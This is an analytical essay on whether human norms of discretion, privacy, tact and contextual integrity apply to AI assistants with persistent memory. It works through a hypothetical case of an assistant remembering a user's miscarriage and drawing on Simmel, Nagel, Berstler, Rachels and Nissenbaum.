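# Human norms of discretion and whether they apply to AI assistants

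## What AI assistants remember and what they can do with it

Discretion is judgement about what to ask a person and which facts about them to use, mention or leave unsaid, including in conversation with them. People expect it of friends, doctors, therapists and household staff, who all learn things they should not repeat.

AI assistants are computer programs that converse in ordinary language and help with writing, planning and personal questions. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are among the best known. Early versions kept nothing from one conversation to the next. Many assistants now have persistent memory, which means they can keep information about a user and use it in later conversations. If a man mentions his divorce while asking about a lease, the assistant may bring it up weeks later in a conversation about holidays. It is an open question which human norms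 of discretion, if any, apply to such a system.

The companies that build or run assistants and hold the data (the providers) have invited the comparison with people. Gaertner (2026), in *A Durable Synthesis of You*, traced how their marketing changed. In February 2024 OpenAI offered memory as a way to avoid repeating information. By April 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, was writing that Copilot "remembers not just what you said, but who you are". Gaertner objects that a friend also forgets, misremembers and checks in, whereas providers keep a log, and much of it consists of a system's inferences about what the user meant.

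### How persistent memory works

An assistant runs on a language model, and the model itself does not normally change when a user talks to it. It works from whatever text the surrounding software puts in front of it, known as its context. Within a single conversation the software sends the earlier messages, or a summary of them, along with each new one, so the assistant can refer to something the user wrote ten minutes ago. A new conversation starts without that text. Sampson and Bogen (2025), in *It’s (Getting) Personal*, a brief for the Center for Democracy & Technology, explained how developers bridge the gap by storing text outside the model and feeding it back in later. The process has three steps:

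1. Software reads the conversation and picks out what may be useful later, such as a name, a place, a family member or a preference.
2. It stores the result, either as separate facts or as a running summary. Some systems also keep the old conversations in a form that the software can search.
3. When the user starts a new conversation, the software places the stored text, or the part of it that looks relevant, before the model together with her message.

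The third step can work in two ways, and the difference matters for discretion. Some systems insert a standing summary into every new chat. The programmer Willison (2025), in *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, cites an investigation by Johann Rehberger suggesting that ChatGPT does this with a detailed, frequently updated summary. Willison got ChatGPT to print his, which included his home in Half Moon Bay, California, his fondness for pelicans, his experiments with prickly pear syrup, and the average length of his messages. The model receives all of this whatever the user asks about, and any of it can affect the answer.

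Other systems search stored passages for the ones closest in meaning to the new request, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Such a system would leave a remark about pelicans in storage during a conversation about tax. But closeness in meaning measures topic, so the system can retrieve a painful memory in response to a cheerful request on a similar topic.

AI assistants store information about users in roughly three forms. A saved item is a single fact that the user can read and delete individually. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* gives the example "Remember that I don't own a car." A summary of chat history draws on many conversations and includes things the user mentioned in passing and never asked the assistant to keep. Project memory stays within one group of related conversations. Willison had wanted project memory so that he could take woodworking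 lessons from an imaginary pangolin without affecting his other work, and OpenAI added it in August 2025.

### The systems in use in late 2026

OpenAI has moved furthest from the list of saved items. *Dreaming*, the company's June 2026 announcement, describes the change. ChatGPT's first memory feature, launched in April 2024, saved notes only during a conversation and usually needed a strong cue, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore in July. The notes then went out of date. In April 2025 the company added a background process, called "dreaming", that reads across past conversations and works out what to carry forward. The 2026 version bases the whole memory system on this process and updates stored memories as time passes. After the trip, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026". OpenAI released this version first to paying subscribers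 in the United States and planned to extend it to other countries and free accounts over the following weeks.

The user can see and correct a memory summary, but it does not contain everything in the memory. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that the summary may omit details that are less relevant or "unsuitable for the summary", but does not explain what makes a detail unsuitable. ChatGPT can also draw on files and on connected apps such as Gmail. Where the option is available, a user can go back to the older list. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* points out that a user can spot and delete a wrong fact that she stated, but a wrong assumption that the system made about her is much harder to see and affects the answers that follow.

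In 2026, Anthropic did nearly the opposite. Claude's older memory, which some business customers still have, was a summary that the software rewrote every 24 hours. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* introduced the newer memory, which consists of short files on separate topics. Claude adds to these files during the conversation, and the user can open, edit or delete each one. By default, Claude does not save information on sensitive subjects such as health, religious beliefs or politics. A user who is tired of explaining her gluten allergy can allow this, and a notice then appears each time Claude saves something sensitive. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* lists a few things that Claude does not store even if the user asks, including criminal history and immigration status.

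Google added a summary page to Gemini in November 2026. The page sorts what Gemini has stored into categories that include background, relationships and work, and shows a history of changes, according to *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit* (Keverenge, 2026) in Android Authority. It is officially for adults in the United States with a paid plan, though Keverenge found it working on a free account elsewhere. When Google extended Gemini's use of past chats to Canada, it turned the setting on by default. Gemini can also import memories that a user exports from a rival assistant, so a remark made to one company's product may resurface in another's.

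According to Microsoft (2026), its Copilot for office work automatically saves key information from conversations, shows a "Memory updated" notice when a user states a preference, and later merges related items and updates outdated ones. One user of Le Chat, an assistant made by the French company Mistral, had told the company that they needed a tool rather than a friend. In *Make Memory work for you* (2025), Mistral AI promised that Le Chat would save information automatically but would always show when it was drawing on a memory, with a link to the source.

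All these providers let users view and delete at least some stored information, but in Claude's current system, deleting a conversation does not delete the memories that came from it. To clear a saved memory from ChatGPT, a user has to delete the memory, the chat where they first shared the information, and any file or connected app that contains it. OpenAI may keep a log of the deleted memory for up to 30 days. Switching memory off does not delete past chats, and some limited use of context for safety continues in rare, high-risk situations.

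Temporary chats, which Anthropic and Mistral call incognito chats, add nothing to memory. In ChatGPT, a temporary chat can still use existing memories unless the user chooses "Unpersonalized" before she starts. Google keeps the text of Gemini's temporary chats for 72 hours, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026). The bigger limitation is that a temporary chat protects only a user who knows beforehand what she is going to say, and people often start a conversation about something else before it turns personal.

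### Five acts and one case

These controls mostly govern storage, but discretion among people has more to do with what they do with a fact once they know it. An assistant can do five things with a fact: keep it, use it silently, mention it to the user, mention it when others are present, and pass it to someone else. It can do some of these without the others.

Suppose a user tells her assistant in March that she has had a miscarriage. She does not ask it to remember or forget this. In June, she opens a new conversation and asks for help with a toast for a colleague's baby shower, without mentioning the miscarriage.

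Whether the assistant still has the fact depends largely on which product she uses. Under Claude's default settings, a miscarriage should not enter memory because it is health information. The March conversation would remain in her history, however, and on a paid plan Claude could find it again if she asked about earlier chats. OpenAI tells ChatGPT users that sensitive information can appear in memory if they share it. Keeping the fact raises the question of whether something she said for one purpose, on one evening, should be available later. Not keeping it is also risky, because if she had told the assistant in January that she was pregnant, and it stored this but kept nothing from March, it might add a line about her own baby to the toast in June. OpenAI lists staying current among its three aims for memory, but its examples are travel and a birthday party, where an outdated note would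 do the user much less harm.

If the assistant has the fact, it may let it shape the toast without mentioning it. This is silent use. The draft might be short, focus on the colleague and leave out the usual joke about who will be next. Perhaps a considerate friend would have written the same thing. But the user may have wanted an ordinary, warm, slightly silly toast, and would have no way of knowing why they got a flat one. Silent use therefore raises the question of whether an assistant may adjust its help for reasons the user cannot see.

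Users sometimes discover by accident that an assistant has silently used what it remembers about them. Willison asked ChatGPT to dress his dog in a pelican costume, and the picture included a sign in the background reading "Half Moon Bay". When he asked about the sign, ChatGPT replied that it had added it partly because he had mentioned being there before. He could ask because the sign was visible, whereas a user who receives a toast can't see that the assistant left out a joke because of something it remembered.

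Open mention, the third act, means stating a remembered fact to the user in a reply. The assistant might write that the occasion could be hard after what happened in March, and offer to keep the toast brief. This reveals no secret, since the user already knows the fact, but she may not want to hear it at that moment, from an assistant she had asked for something else. She might be relieved that she did not have to explain, or she might have got through the day without thinking about it until the assistant mentioned it.

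Some products already distinguish between mentioning information and keeping it. ChatGPT offers the option "Don't mention this again", which reduces future references to a piece of information but leaves the original source in place. Users can also give the instruction in their own words; OpenAI's example is "don't bring up Stan again". Other features make this kind of discretion harder. ChatGPT may list below a reply the past chats that contributed to it, and Le Chat links to the source of a memory. A link to the March conversation below the toast would let the user see why the draft reads as it does, but it would also bring up the miscarriage, however carefully the assistant had worded the toast.

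A remark that is considerate in private can expose the user when other people can hear or read it. 9to5Google's *Gemini Live can now access your past chats Memory, Connected Apps info* (2026) reported in June that Google's voice mode can draw on memories of past chats. If the user rehearses her toast aloud in the office kitchen, a kind word about the miscarriage could reveal it to colleagues she may not have told. The assistant would need some idea of who is present, or a rule for when it does not know. Other people may also read a written conversation later. OpenAI leaves out the list of memory sources when a user shares a chat by link, but if the reply itself mentions the miscarriage, anyone she shares the chat with can read about it.

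An assistant can also pass the fact to someone outside the conversation. Suppose the user asks the assistant to tell the host that she will have to leave early, and the assistant, trying to be helpful, gives the reason. Such disclosures have become easier as assistants have taken on more work. Claude's memory now extends to Cowork, Anthropic's tool for carrying out office tasks, and one of the company's examples is drafting an update for the user's manager. Google warns that Gemini can make mistakes such as "sharing your data with third parties unexpectedly". Web search is a less obvious route, since ChatGPT may use remembered details to word its queries. OpenAI's examples are location and diet, but a search for toasts suited to someone who has recently lost a pregnancy would work the same way. All these cases raise the question of who may learn of the miscarriage and whose permission that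 requires. The possible recipients include the host and the provider, which has had the user's words since March.

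## Discretion told apart from privacy, confidentiality, secrecy and tact

If the assistant tells the host about the miscarriage, she learns something she did not know. Mentioning it to the user while she is planning a toast reveals nothing new to anyone, but the user may still feel that the assistant should have kept quiet. Privacy, confidentiality, secrecy, tact and discretion are different things, though people often use the words interchangeably to describe such failures, and an assistant can get one of them right and another wrong.

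### What each word means

Discretion applies to what people say to someone's face as well as to what they tell others. Confidentiality is the narrower duty not to pass on what one has learned in trust. People usually owe it because of a role, such as doctor or lawyer, whose professional code spells it out. Suppose a friend tells nobody about your bankruptcy but brings it up every time the two of you split a bill. He has kept your confidence but is still indiscreet. A neighbour who sees bailiffs carrying out your furniture owes you no confidentiality, because you entrusted him with nothing, but he is being discreet if he tells nobody and doesn't mention it to you.

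Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of privacy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Privacy* describes two common approaches. One defines privacy as the extent to which others cannot get at a person or information about them, and the other defines it as control over that access. A standard objection to the first is that someone who has fallen into a crevasse is beyond everyone's reach, but we would not say he is enjoying his privacy. Both approaches describe the position of the person the information is about, whereas discretion is something other people exercise. A woman whose whole village knows about her divorce has little privacy left in the matter, but her neighbours can still treat her with discretion.

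Secrecy is deliberate concealment. According to the same encyclopedia entry, medical data are private but not secret, since many people in a health system see them, while state secrets are secret but not private. Keeping a secret also does not make someone discreet. A blackmailer guards a secret as carefully as a best friend would, but he does so because he can't use it as a threat once it is out.

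Tact is choosing when and how to say something so as not to hurt or embarrass. A colleague who waits until you are alone and then gently asks about a miscarriage you have never mentioned to her is being tactful, but may well be indiscreet. Another colleague never raises the subject but stares at the floor whenever someone talks about children, which is discreet but tactless. Likewise, an assistant that mentions the miscarriage in a draft toast may be wrong to bring it up, however kindly it words the sentence.

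### Simmel on leaving alone what others do not show

In *The Sociology of Secrecy and of Secret Societies*, the German sociologist Georg Simmel (1906) observed that people can deal with each other only if they know something about each other, but that their relationships also depend on not knowing certain things. He thought discretion was most typical among acquaintances, who know that the other person exists and what he shows in company, but little more.

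Simmel distinguished discretion from respect for secrets. Respecting a secret means leaving alone what someone wants to hide. Discretion is broader, because it means staying away from everything the other person has not chosen to reveal. In Simmel's words, "what is not revealed may yet not be known". A discreet person therefore does not question a reserved acquaintance, even one who is hiding nothing.

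Simmel explained discretion by analogy with property. He held that possessions are an extension of their owner, so taking them wrongs the person. He thought people also have a "spiritual private property" in their inner lives, and he defined discretion as a "sense of justice with respect to the sphere of the intimate contents of life". On this account, people owe each other discretion, and an intrusive question is a small injustice as well as bad manners.

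Simmel also used the analogy with property to argue that societies may limit a person's claim to discretion, just as they tax property and restrict how people acquire it. Someone entering a long business contract, for example, may look into the other party's past and character. An employer and a prospective servant may look into each other in the same way.

Simmel found it much harder to say what people may infer. He argued that dwelling on someone's unguarded words, or on a blush at the mention of a name, can be as violent as listening at keyholes, although most people assume they are free to know whatever they can work out by watching and thinking. But he admitted that such conclusions often come to mind unbidden, so even an honourable person can't prevent them. He concluded that no general rule could settle the matter and that each individual has to judge. The same problem arises with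 AI assistants, whose memories include conclusions that the user never stated. Their providers have less excuse than Simmel's honourable person, because they decide whether their software will draw such conclusions and store them.

Much of Simmel's account concerns finding things out, but the user in the miscarriage case volunteered the fact, so his remarks on friendship fit her situation better. He observed that modern people tend to have "differentiated" friendships, in which they are close to one person through sympathy, to another through shared ideas, and to a third through religion. Each friend must stay out of the parts of the other's life that the friendship does not include. On this view, a man who discusses theology with a friend and happens to know that the friend's marriage is in trouble should stick to theology unless the friend brings up the marriage. Similarly, a user who asks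 for help with a toast might be letting the assistant into only one part of her life.

Simmel wanted some reserve even in marriage, partly because he thought that spouses who reveal everything at the start soon have nothing left to discover, and the marriage becomes dull. This reason does not apply to an AI assistant, which does not need to keep finding its user fascinating.

Coll (2012), in *The social dynamics of secrecy*, reads Simmel as describing what we now call privacy, and stresses that people redraw its boundary in every encounter. A customer will tell a baker her favourite bread but not her underwear size. In a clothes shop she will give her size but would find a question about bread odd. People make these judgements without much thought, by looking at whoever is in front of them. In Coll's research on loyalty cards, a middle-aged woman disliked giving her date of birth to a man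 at a service desk because he was younger than she was, but she was not troubled by what the company might do with it. Coll argues that this spontaneous judgement fails when people fill in a web form, because they cannot see who will receive the information. An AI assistant is a confusing case because it converses like a person, which gives the user someone to respond to, but its provider receives the same words.

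### Nagel and Goffman on things everyone knows

The American philosopher Thomas Nagel was more interested in what people do about things they already know. He published his essay "Concealment and Exposure" in 1998, during the scandal over Bill Clinton's affair with Monica Lewinsky, and later reprinted it in a book of the same title. D'Arcy sets out the argument in a 2005 review of the book, also titled *Concealment And Exposure*.

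Nagel starts from "the sheer chaotic, tropical luxuriance of the inner life". People have far more thoughts, desires and impulses than they could ever present to each other. If they exposed all of them, they would be in constant conflict and could not keep up ordinary dealings. So they hold back much of their own inner life and tactfully decline to acknowledge much of what they notice in others. This restraint also protects the inner life, because people can think and feel more freely when they do not have to answer to others for all of it.

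Nagel argues that such reticence is not lying, because everyone understands the convention. When a guest praises a dull dinner, the host knows that guests customarily say such things, so the remark misleads nobody.

The MIT philosopher Sam Berstler gives an example in *The Structure of Open Secrets* that shows what Nagel had in mind. A grandmother leaves an unfairly large share of her money to her favourite son, Chet, who is already rich and did little for her. Everyone in the family knows that the will is unfair and that Chet would make a scene and break off contact if they said so. When Chet remarks on how fair the will is, his niece agrees. Berstler quotes Nagel's view that people's "intimacy would not survive" some open confrontations.

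D'Arcy explains why many people who care about social justice reject Nagel's wider position. Nagel wanted public institutions, and even etiquette, to stay neutral about private attitudes. That would protect a sexist employer's contempt for his female staff in the same way as a grieving person's feelings. The objection has force against Nagel's politics but less against his point about conversation, since someone can think that some attitudes need challenging and still see why a family might avoid discussing the will.

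The sociologist Erving Goffman, who studied everyday encounters from the 1950s on, described what one might call tactful inattention, which is behaving as though one had not noticed something that would embarrass another person. Berstler draws on his idea of "face", roughly a person's social standing in an encounter. Face depends mainly on what people openly take for granted together, and much less on what they all know. Suppose a friend asks you for an outrageous favour and you answer "Sure" with a slight hesitation. She hears the hesitation and finds a reason to withdraw the request. You both know that you did not want to do it, but neither of you has had to deal with a refusal.

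Goffman's distinction helps explain why openly mentioning a fact can hurt a user who already knows it. The mention gives her something else to deal with. If the assistant writes that the baby shower may be hard for her, she has to thank it, correct it or ignore it, and any of these distracts her from the toast.

When a friend says nothing about the miscarriage, the user can recognise his silence as kindness because she knows that he knows about it. With an assistant, she often cannot tell whether it is leaving the subject alone or stored nothing about it in March. She gets the practical benefit of the silence, but not the comfort of knowing that someone was being considerate.

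### When silence becomes an open secret

Nagel and Goffman both make silence about known facts look valuable, but Berstler examines cases where it goes badly wrong. Many people in Hollywood knew something of how the producer Harvey Weinstein treated women, and they joked about it for years without openly confronting it. Berstler also discusses *The Assistant*, a film modelled on his company, in which a young employee tries to report her boss to human resources. The man she speaks to appears not to follow her hints, then suggests that she is risking her job. As she leaves, he shows that he understood her all along by telling her not to worry, because she is not the boss's type.

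Berstler defines an open secret by four conditions: the fact is true; most members of a group jointly believe it, meaning that they believe it, believe that the others believe it, and so on; a social norm forbids them to acknowledge it; and the shared belief and the norm are themselves open secrets. Under the last condition, people also do not talk about their silence, and they cannot mention that restriction either. One whistleblower quoted in the paper offered to keep quiet, resign or transfer if her boss would discuss the problem with her. He refused, and "he wouldn't talk about not doing it".

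In a group with an open secret, anyone who says "we don't talk about that here" has already broken the rule. Other norms of silence can be mentioned without being broken. If a hiring committee agrees to ignore where candidates took their doctorates and someone brings up a degree from Princeton, a colleague can remind him of the agreement, and a member who thinks it foolish can propose dropping it. Members of a family that has stopped arguing about politics can also remind each other of the rule or propose dropping it.

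The harm follows from this structure. People who cannot acknowledge a problem cannot plan together to solve it, and someone who learns of another victim has no acceptable way to tell colleagues. Members also cannot easily argue for ending the silence, because doing so would break it. Over time they may begin to doubt what they know. Berstler adds that newcomers show they belong by keeping quiet, so even people with nothing to fear from the boss have a reason to protect him.

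Berstler allows that a silence can be acceptable even when nobody may discuss it. The family's silence about Chet's will is an open secret too, and may be the best they can do. In another of Berstler's cases, an office worker discovers that her colleague Paris has a "fursona", an animal character that some people dress up as, often for sexual pleasure. She tells everyone. Paris is furious and embarrassed, and it may be kindest if nobody ever mentions the matter again, or even mentions that they are avoiding it. MIT's *Why open secrets are a big problem* (2024) quotes Berstler: "sometimes not acknowledging things can be very productive". In every case, though, the spiral makes a silence hard to correct if it turns out to be a bad one.

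So something more is needed to separate a discreet silence from a harmful open secret. Berstler's *Non-Epistemic Deniability* provides part of it by distinguishing norms of silence by their purpose. Some limit conflict within a group, while open secrecy norms stop the group from acting on what it knows. Preventing action matters a great deal when there is something to be done, as there was about Weinstein. It hardly matters in Paris's case, because colleagues have no business doing anything about the fursona.

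It also matters whom the silence protects and who can end it. Discretion usually protects the person the fact is about, and that person can end it. A woman whose friends avoid the subject of her miscarriage can tell them she would like to talk about it, or thank them for not asking, without being punished. In another of Berstler's examples, a mother and son silently clean up around a father who has passed out drunk, repeatedly throughout the son's childhood. The fact concerns the father, but the son has to live with it and has no acceptable way to raise it. Of these tests, asking who can end the silence seems the most useful, because it works even when people disagree about whether the silence is doing harm.

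An assistant that leaves the miscarriage out of the toast can pass this test if it answers truthfully when the user asks what it remembers and whether that affected the toast. If it denied remembering anything, its silence would be ordinary secrecy toward the user rather than discretion. It would not quite be an open secret either, because the user might not know there was anything to acknowledge.

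### Rachels on why people tell different things to different people

The question remains why people should want such boundaries when they have done nothing shameful. In 1975 the American philosopher James Rachels gave an answer that later writers on privacy still discuss. He accepted that privacy sometimes protects people in competition, as when a chess player studies an adjourned game without letting his opponent see his conclusions. But he wanted an explanation that also covered ordinary life. His argument runs roughly as follows:

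1. People want to have different kinds of relationships, with friends, spouses, employers, doctors and others.
2. What makes a relationship the kind it is consists partly in how the people in it behave towards each other and what they share.
3. To keep her relationships different, a person therefore has to share different things with different people.
4. She can do this only if she has some control over who has access to her and to information about her.
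5. So this control, which is what privacy gives her, is valuable even when she has nothing to hide.

Malloggi (2017) quotes Rachels's description of privacy as "the ability to control who has access to us and to information ...". The legal philosopher Charles Fried made a similar argument in 1968. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought privacy lets people adjust their degrees of friendship, because they tell close friends more than they tell others.

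Rachels's second premise suggests a reply to the objection that a person who behaves differently with different people is a hypocrite. If being someone's teacher and being someone's wife partly consist of behaving in different ways, then a woman who is stern in class and silly at home is behaving properly in each relationship, not hiding her true self from her students or her spouse.

The second premise is also the weakest. Santa Clara University's *Why We Care About Privacy* summarises Rachels as holding that the amount of personal information people share partly determines how intimate they are. It can only do so partly, because patients tell their doctors things they keep from their closest friends, and this does not make the doctor a closer friend. Julie Inness, in *A Response to Some Philosophical Questions About Privacy*, argues that a matter is intimate when it draws its meaning and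 value from a person's love, liking or care, and that privacy is control over decisions about such matters. She denies that privacy gets its value from promoting relationships. Her account fits assistants better on this point, since a woman can type a great deal about her miscarriage into a chat window without becoming close to anyone.

Judith Jarvis Thomson, writing in the same year as Rachels, doubted that privacy needs its own theory. She argued that every violation of privacy is a violation of some other right, such as a property right or a right not to have others listen in. T. M. Scanlon replied that people have a distinct interest in being free from certain intrusions. The friend who keeps mentioning your bankruptcy is a difficult case for Thomson's approach, because he has taken nothing, overheard nothing, and perhaps violated no right at all. If so, even a complete list of rights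 will miss much of what people mean by discretion.

Rachels's argument also leaves out what happens after a person has shared something. The user controlled whether to tell the assistant about the miscarriage, but what happened to that information afterwards depended largely on how the system and its provider handled it. When a person confides in a friend, she gives up some of her control and relies on the friend's discretion instead. She can tell different things to different friends because she expects each of them to use some judgement afterwards.

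If people need control over information to keep their relationships distinct, as Rachels argued, then relationships should have become more alike as computing let companies gather more personal data. Later reconsideration of Rachels suggests that this need not happen, because a database entry lacks the context that makes sharing information part of a relationship. A shop that records what a woman buys does not come to stand in the same relationship to her as her sister, even if the sister knows less about her shopping.

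That defence is weaker for an assistant with persistent memory. Such an assistant may keep the reasons and worries behind a fact and bring them up in conversation, which a shop's database cannot do. Users also bring it matters they would once have divided among, say, an accountant, a former colleague and a friend. In one week a woman might ask it to check her tax return, improve a job application and help her decide whether to leave her husband. Project memory, which Willison wanted for his woodworking lessons, restores some of the separation between such matters, but the user has to set it up. Deciding which facts should stay in which part of a person's life depends on what each social setting requires, which Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity tries to explain.

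## Contextual integrity: privacy as appropriate flow of information

Helen Nissenbaum developed contextual integrity to explain why people object to some uses of information that was never secret. *Protecting Privacy in an Information Age* (Nissenbaum, 1998) calls this the problem of privacy in public. Most people think they have grounds for complaint if a data broker compiles a record of everything they buy, even though other shoppers can see what is in their trolleys. Theories that divide information into public and private have trouble explaining why.

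In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), Nissenbaum proposed that people who gather or pass on personal information should follow the norms of the context it belongs to. She built on the political philosopher Michael Walzer's idea of separate "spheres of justice", and developed the theory in full in her 2010 book, *Privacy in Context*. In extracts collected by the university networking consortium Internet2, she calls privacy a right to live in a world where information mostly flows as people expect, and where those expectations have moral and social support. She denies that it is a right to control information or to keep others away from it.

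*Privacy in Context*, a short essay by Nissenbaum with the same title as her book, gives the example of electronic road tolls. Toll tags change what others can learn about drivers, even though drivers are in plain view either way. A toll collector who took cash did not know who the driver was and could remember little about the car. The tag sends a number to a central database that holds past trips and credit card details, keeps the record permanently, and lets many other people consult it. An assistant that once discarded each conversation and now stores it has changed in much the same way.

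### The five parameters

Nissenbaum uses "flow" as a neutral word for information passing from one party to another, and she doesn't object to sharing in itself. A flow respects privacy if it follows the norms of its social context, such as health care, education or family life. Each context has its own roles, activities, norms and purposes. Health care has doctors and patients, examinations and blood tests, rules about who may see a file, and aims such as curing disease and relieving pain. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) added that purposes define a context more than anything else, although people argue about them the most.

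A full description of a flow specifies five things, which she calls parameters. The table lists them for a patient talking to her doctor and for three flows in the baby-shower case.

| Parameter | Patient tells doctor | User tells assistant in March | Assistant mentions it to user in June | Assistant tells the host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject (whom the information is about) | The patient | The user | The user | The user |
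| Sender | The patient | The user | The assistant | The assistant |
| Recipient | The doctor | The assistant and its provider | The user | The host |
| Type of information | Symptoms and medical history | A miscarriage | A miscarriage | A miscarriage, as the reason for leaving early |
| Transmission principle (the condition for the flow) | In confidence, because the doctor needs it to treat her | Unsettled: for that conversation only, or for all later ones | Unsettled | Only with the user's consent |

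Leaving out one parameter makes the description ambiguous. "The doctor passed on the test result" could describe a referral to a specialist or a call to the patient's employer.

The transmission principle is the least familiar of the five. Examples include confidentiality, consent, need, entitlement, purchase and legal compulsion, as when a witness under oath must answer. Reciprocity is another example. It is common between friends, who tell each other about their lives, but a patient does not expect to hear about her doctor's health. Nissenbaum treats consent as one principle among many, and a flow can be wrong even when the user has clicked "I agree". Many privacy policies treat consent as the only principle that matters.

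The patient's column is easy to fill in because doctors and patients have had a long time to work out what to expect of each other. The March column is harder, starting with the recipient. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (Taheri, Carrington and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 disabled adults in the United States about what they tell AI assistants. Six found it easier to tell an assistant about their disability than to tell people, mainly because the assistant would not judge them. Three thought mostly about the company that stores the data, and told the assistant less than they would tell a person they trusted. The researchers concluded that both groups applied the norms they use with people, but to different recipients. Twelve interviews are too few to show how common either view is, but they do show why "the assistant" is too vague an entry for the recipient.

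The question becomes harder when assistants act on a user's behalf. *The 8th PrivaCI Symposium Report* (Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider, 2026) describes a June 2026 panel discussion about AI agents that included Nissenbaum. Participants worried that calling software an "agent" can hide who is really acting, where the data goes and whose commercial interests it serves.

The transmission principle for March is also unclear. When assistants had no memory between conversations, a user could assume that her words would be used only in that conversation. Taheri and colleagues argue that memory changes this principle, because something a person says once, for one purpose, becomes available in every later conversation. The other four parameters can stay the same.

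### How the theory judges a new practice

The first of the two steps in Nissenbaum's procedure is to compare the new flow with the established norms of its context. If any parameter has changed in a way those norms do not allow, the practice is a prima facie violation, meaning that it counts as a violation unless someone can justify it. Established norms get this benefit of the doubt because, she argues, a long-standing norm usually represents a settled compromise between people with different interests.

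The second step asks whether the new practice is better than the old one. Nissenbaum lists three things to examine:

1. The interests of those affected, including who gains and who loses.
2. General moral and political values, such as autonomy, fairness and freedom of speech.
3. The purposes and values of the context itself.

Nissenbaum thinks most privacy debates neglect the third. Medical confidentiality protects patients from embarrassment and discrimination, but an employer or a drug company could reply that it has interests too. The purpose of health care gives a further reason for confidentiality, because patients who fear exposure may lie to their doctors or stay away, which endangers their own health and sometimes other people's. The same purpose can also count against the patient's wishes. She accepts that doctors may depart from strict confidentiality to report certain infectious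 diseases to public health officials, because reporting helps prevent illness.

Voting shows how much privacy norms depend on purpose. Citizens vote in secret, which protects them from pressure and gives each an equal voice. Their representatives face some of the same pressures but vote openly, because voters need to hold them to account.

The procedure gives a less certain answer for the assistant that keeps the March conversation. If the norm was that help with one evening's problem stays with that evening, memory departs from it and needs a justification. The user doesn't have to explain herself again, and the assistant won't congratulate her on a pregnancy that has ended. The provider gets a more useful product and more data. Whether memory respects her autonomy depends largely on whether she knows about it and can delete things. Memory may also undermine the purpose of the conversation,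 because a person who expects to hear about her miscarriage again may not mention it, even when she needs help. Two of the people Taheri and colleagues interviewed already repeat their needs in each new session so that the assistant saves nothing.

### When the recipient already knows

If the assistant mentions the miscarriage in June, the user is both the subject and the recipient of the information, and no outsider learns anything. It is not obvious that a theory about information flow is useful here.

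The theory does allow for norms about what people may hear about themselves. Nissenbaum cites an American health-privacy rule under which a patient may see her psychotherapy notes only if her psychiatrist approves. But the therapist's observations in those notes may be new to the patient, whereas the user already knows about her miscarriage. Reminding her is still a flow in Nissenbaum's neutral sense, because information passes from one party to another, though it would be odd to call it a disclosure.

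One explanation of what went wrong is that the assistant carried the fact from one context into another, which KC, Neekhra and colleagues (2026) call "contextual migration" in *Beyond Disclosure*. In their example, a user shares medical information while seeking health advice, and the assistant later uses it when drafting an email to a colleague. They argue that this can be wrong even if the user turned on memory herself, because she expected the information to be used only for health advice.

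That example does not settle the baby-shower case, since the colleague may learn something from the email. In a longer example from the same paper, information also reaches an outsider. A cancer survivor who is legally entitled not to declare the illness asks a chatbot for help with an insurance form. The chatbot uses its memory of earlier conversations to draft answers that omit the cancer but mention regular hospital follow-ups. The insurer's software then rates the applicant as a higher risk.

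Taheri and colleagues report an incident that comes closer. One participant had set up separate personas for nutrition and mental health in the same assistant. When the participant asked, outside both personas, where to go for dinner with a friend, the assistant warned that the idea didn't fit their diet. The participant objected that they hadn't been asking the nutrition persona. Nobody else had learned about the diet, but the assistant had brought it up in the wrong conversation.

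This counts as a breach of contextual integrity only if a single assistant can serve several contexts. In *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy*, Nissenbaum (2015) compared four meanings of "context" in an American policy debate: a technical platform, a business model, an industry and a social domain. If the platform is the context, everything a user types into ChatGPT belongs to the same context, so nothing crosses a boundary. If the business model is the context, the provider largely decides what users should expect. Nissenbaum argues for social domains, which would place the March conversation in health care, or perhaps in something like friendship, and the toast in working life.

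A further difficulty is that the same assistant had the information all along. We would not say that a friend violates a woman's privacy by remembering her miscarriage at a baby shower. But Nissenbaum identifies senders and recipients by role, which suggests an answer. A doctor who brings up your blood test at the tennis club is using in one role what she learned in another. An assistant arguably does something similar when it uses what it learned as a health adviser to write a speech.

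A sixth parameter, for use, would deal with this more directly. Anupam Datta, who worked with Nissenbaum to formalize the theory, urged her to add one. Nissenbaum wrote in 2019 that she was increasingly persuaded, though she was thinking of companies that acquire data by buying the firm that holds it. With this parameter, a norm could allow the user to tell the assistant about her miscarriage for use only in that evening's conversation. It would also cover silent use.

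Stopping at Nissenbaum's first step would mean treating too many cases of carrying a fact across contexts as wrong. One participant in the study had told ChatGPT about using a wheelchair, and it later offered accessible suggestions without a reminder. Seven of the 12 participants welcomed this kind of memory because it spared them from repeating themselves. Nissenbaum's second step can allow such cases. So can a test that two participants proposed, based on whether the old information is relevant to the new request. One of them also wanted the assistant to explain why it was bringing the information up.

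However, a test of relevance does not protect the user at the baby shower. A recent miscarriage is relevant to a toast about a baby, which is partly why the reminder is painful. Checking whether the information has crossed a boundary between contexts can also fail to protect her. Suppose she had told the assistant about the miscarriage in March while asking for help declining a different colleague's baby shower. The context in June would be the same, so the fact would have crossed no boundary, but the reminder could hurt just as much.

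Alternatively, her privacy is intact and the assistant has broken another norm, such as tact. This explains why timing and wording matter so much. The same user might be glad of a kind word at home in the evening and hate it at her desk ten minutes before the party. Nissenbaum's 2004 article included a separate norm of appropriateness, about what is fitting to reveal in a context. She later merged it into the five parameters. By that norm, a personnel officer should not ask about an applicant's marital status, though someone on a date may. But the norm does not quite cover a reminder, because the assistant reveals nothing.

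Tact concerns what the assistant says, so it cannot explain why someone might object to the assistant having the information at all. One participant did not mind an assistant remembering skin problems but might not want it to remember questions about "feminine health". That is an objection to the assistant keeping the information, however gently it might mention it later.

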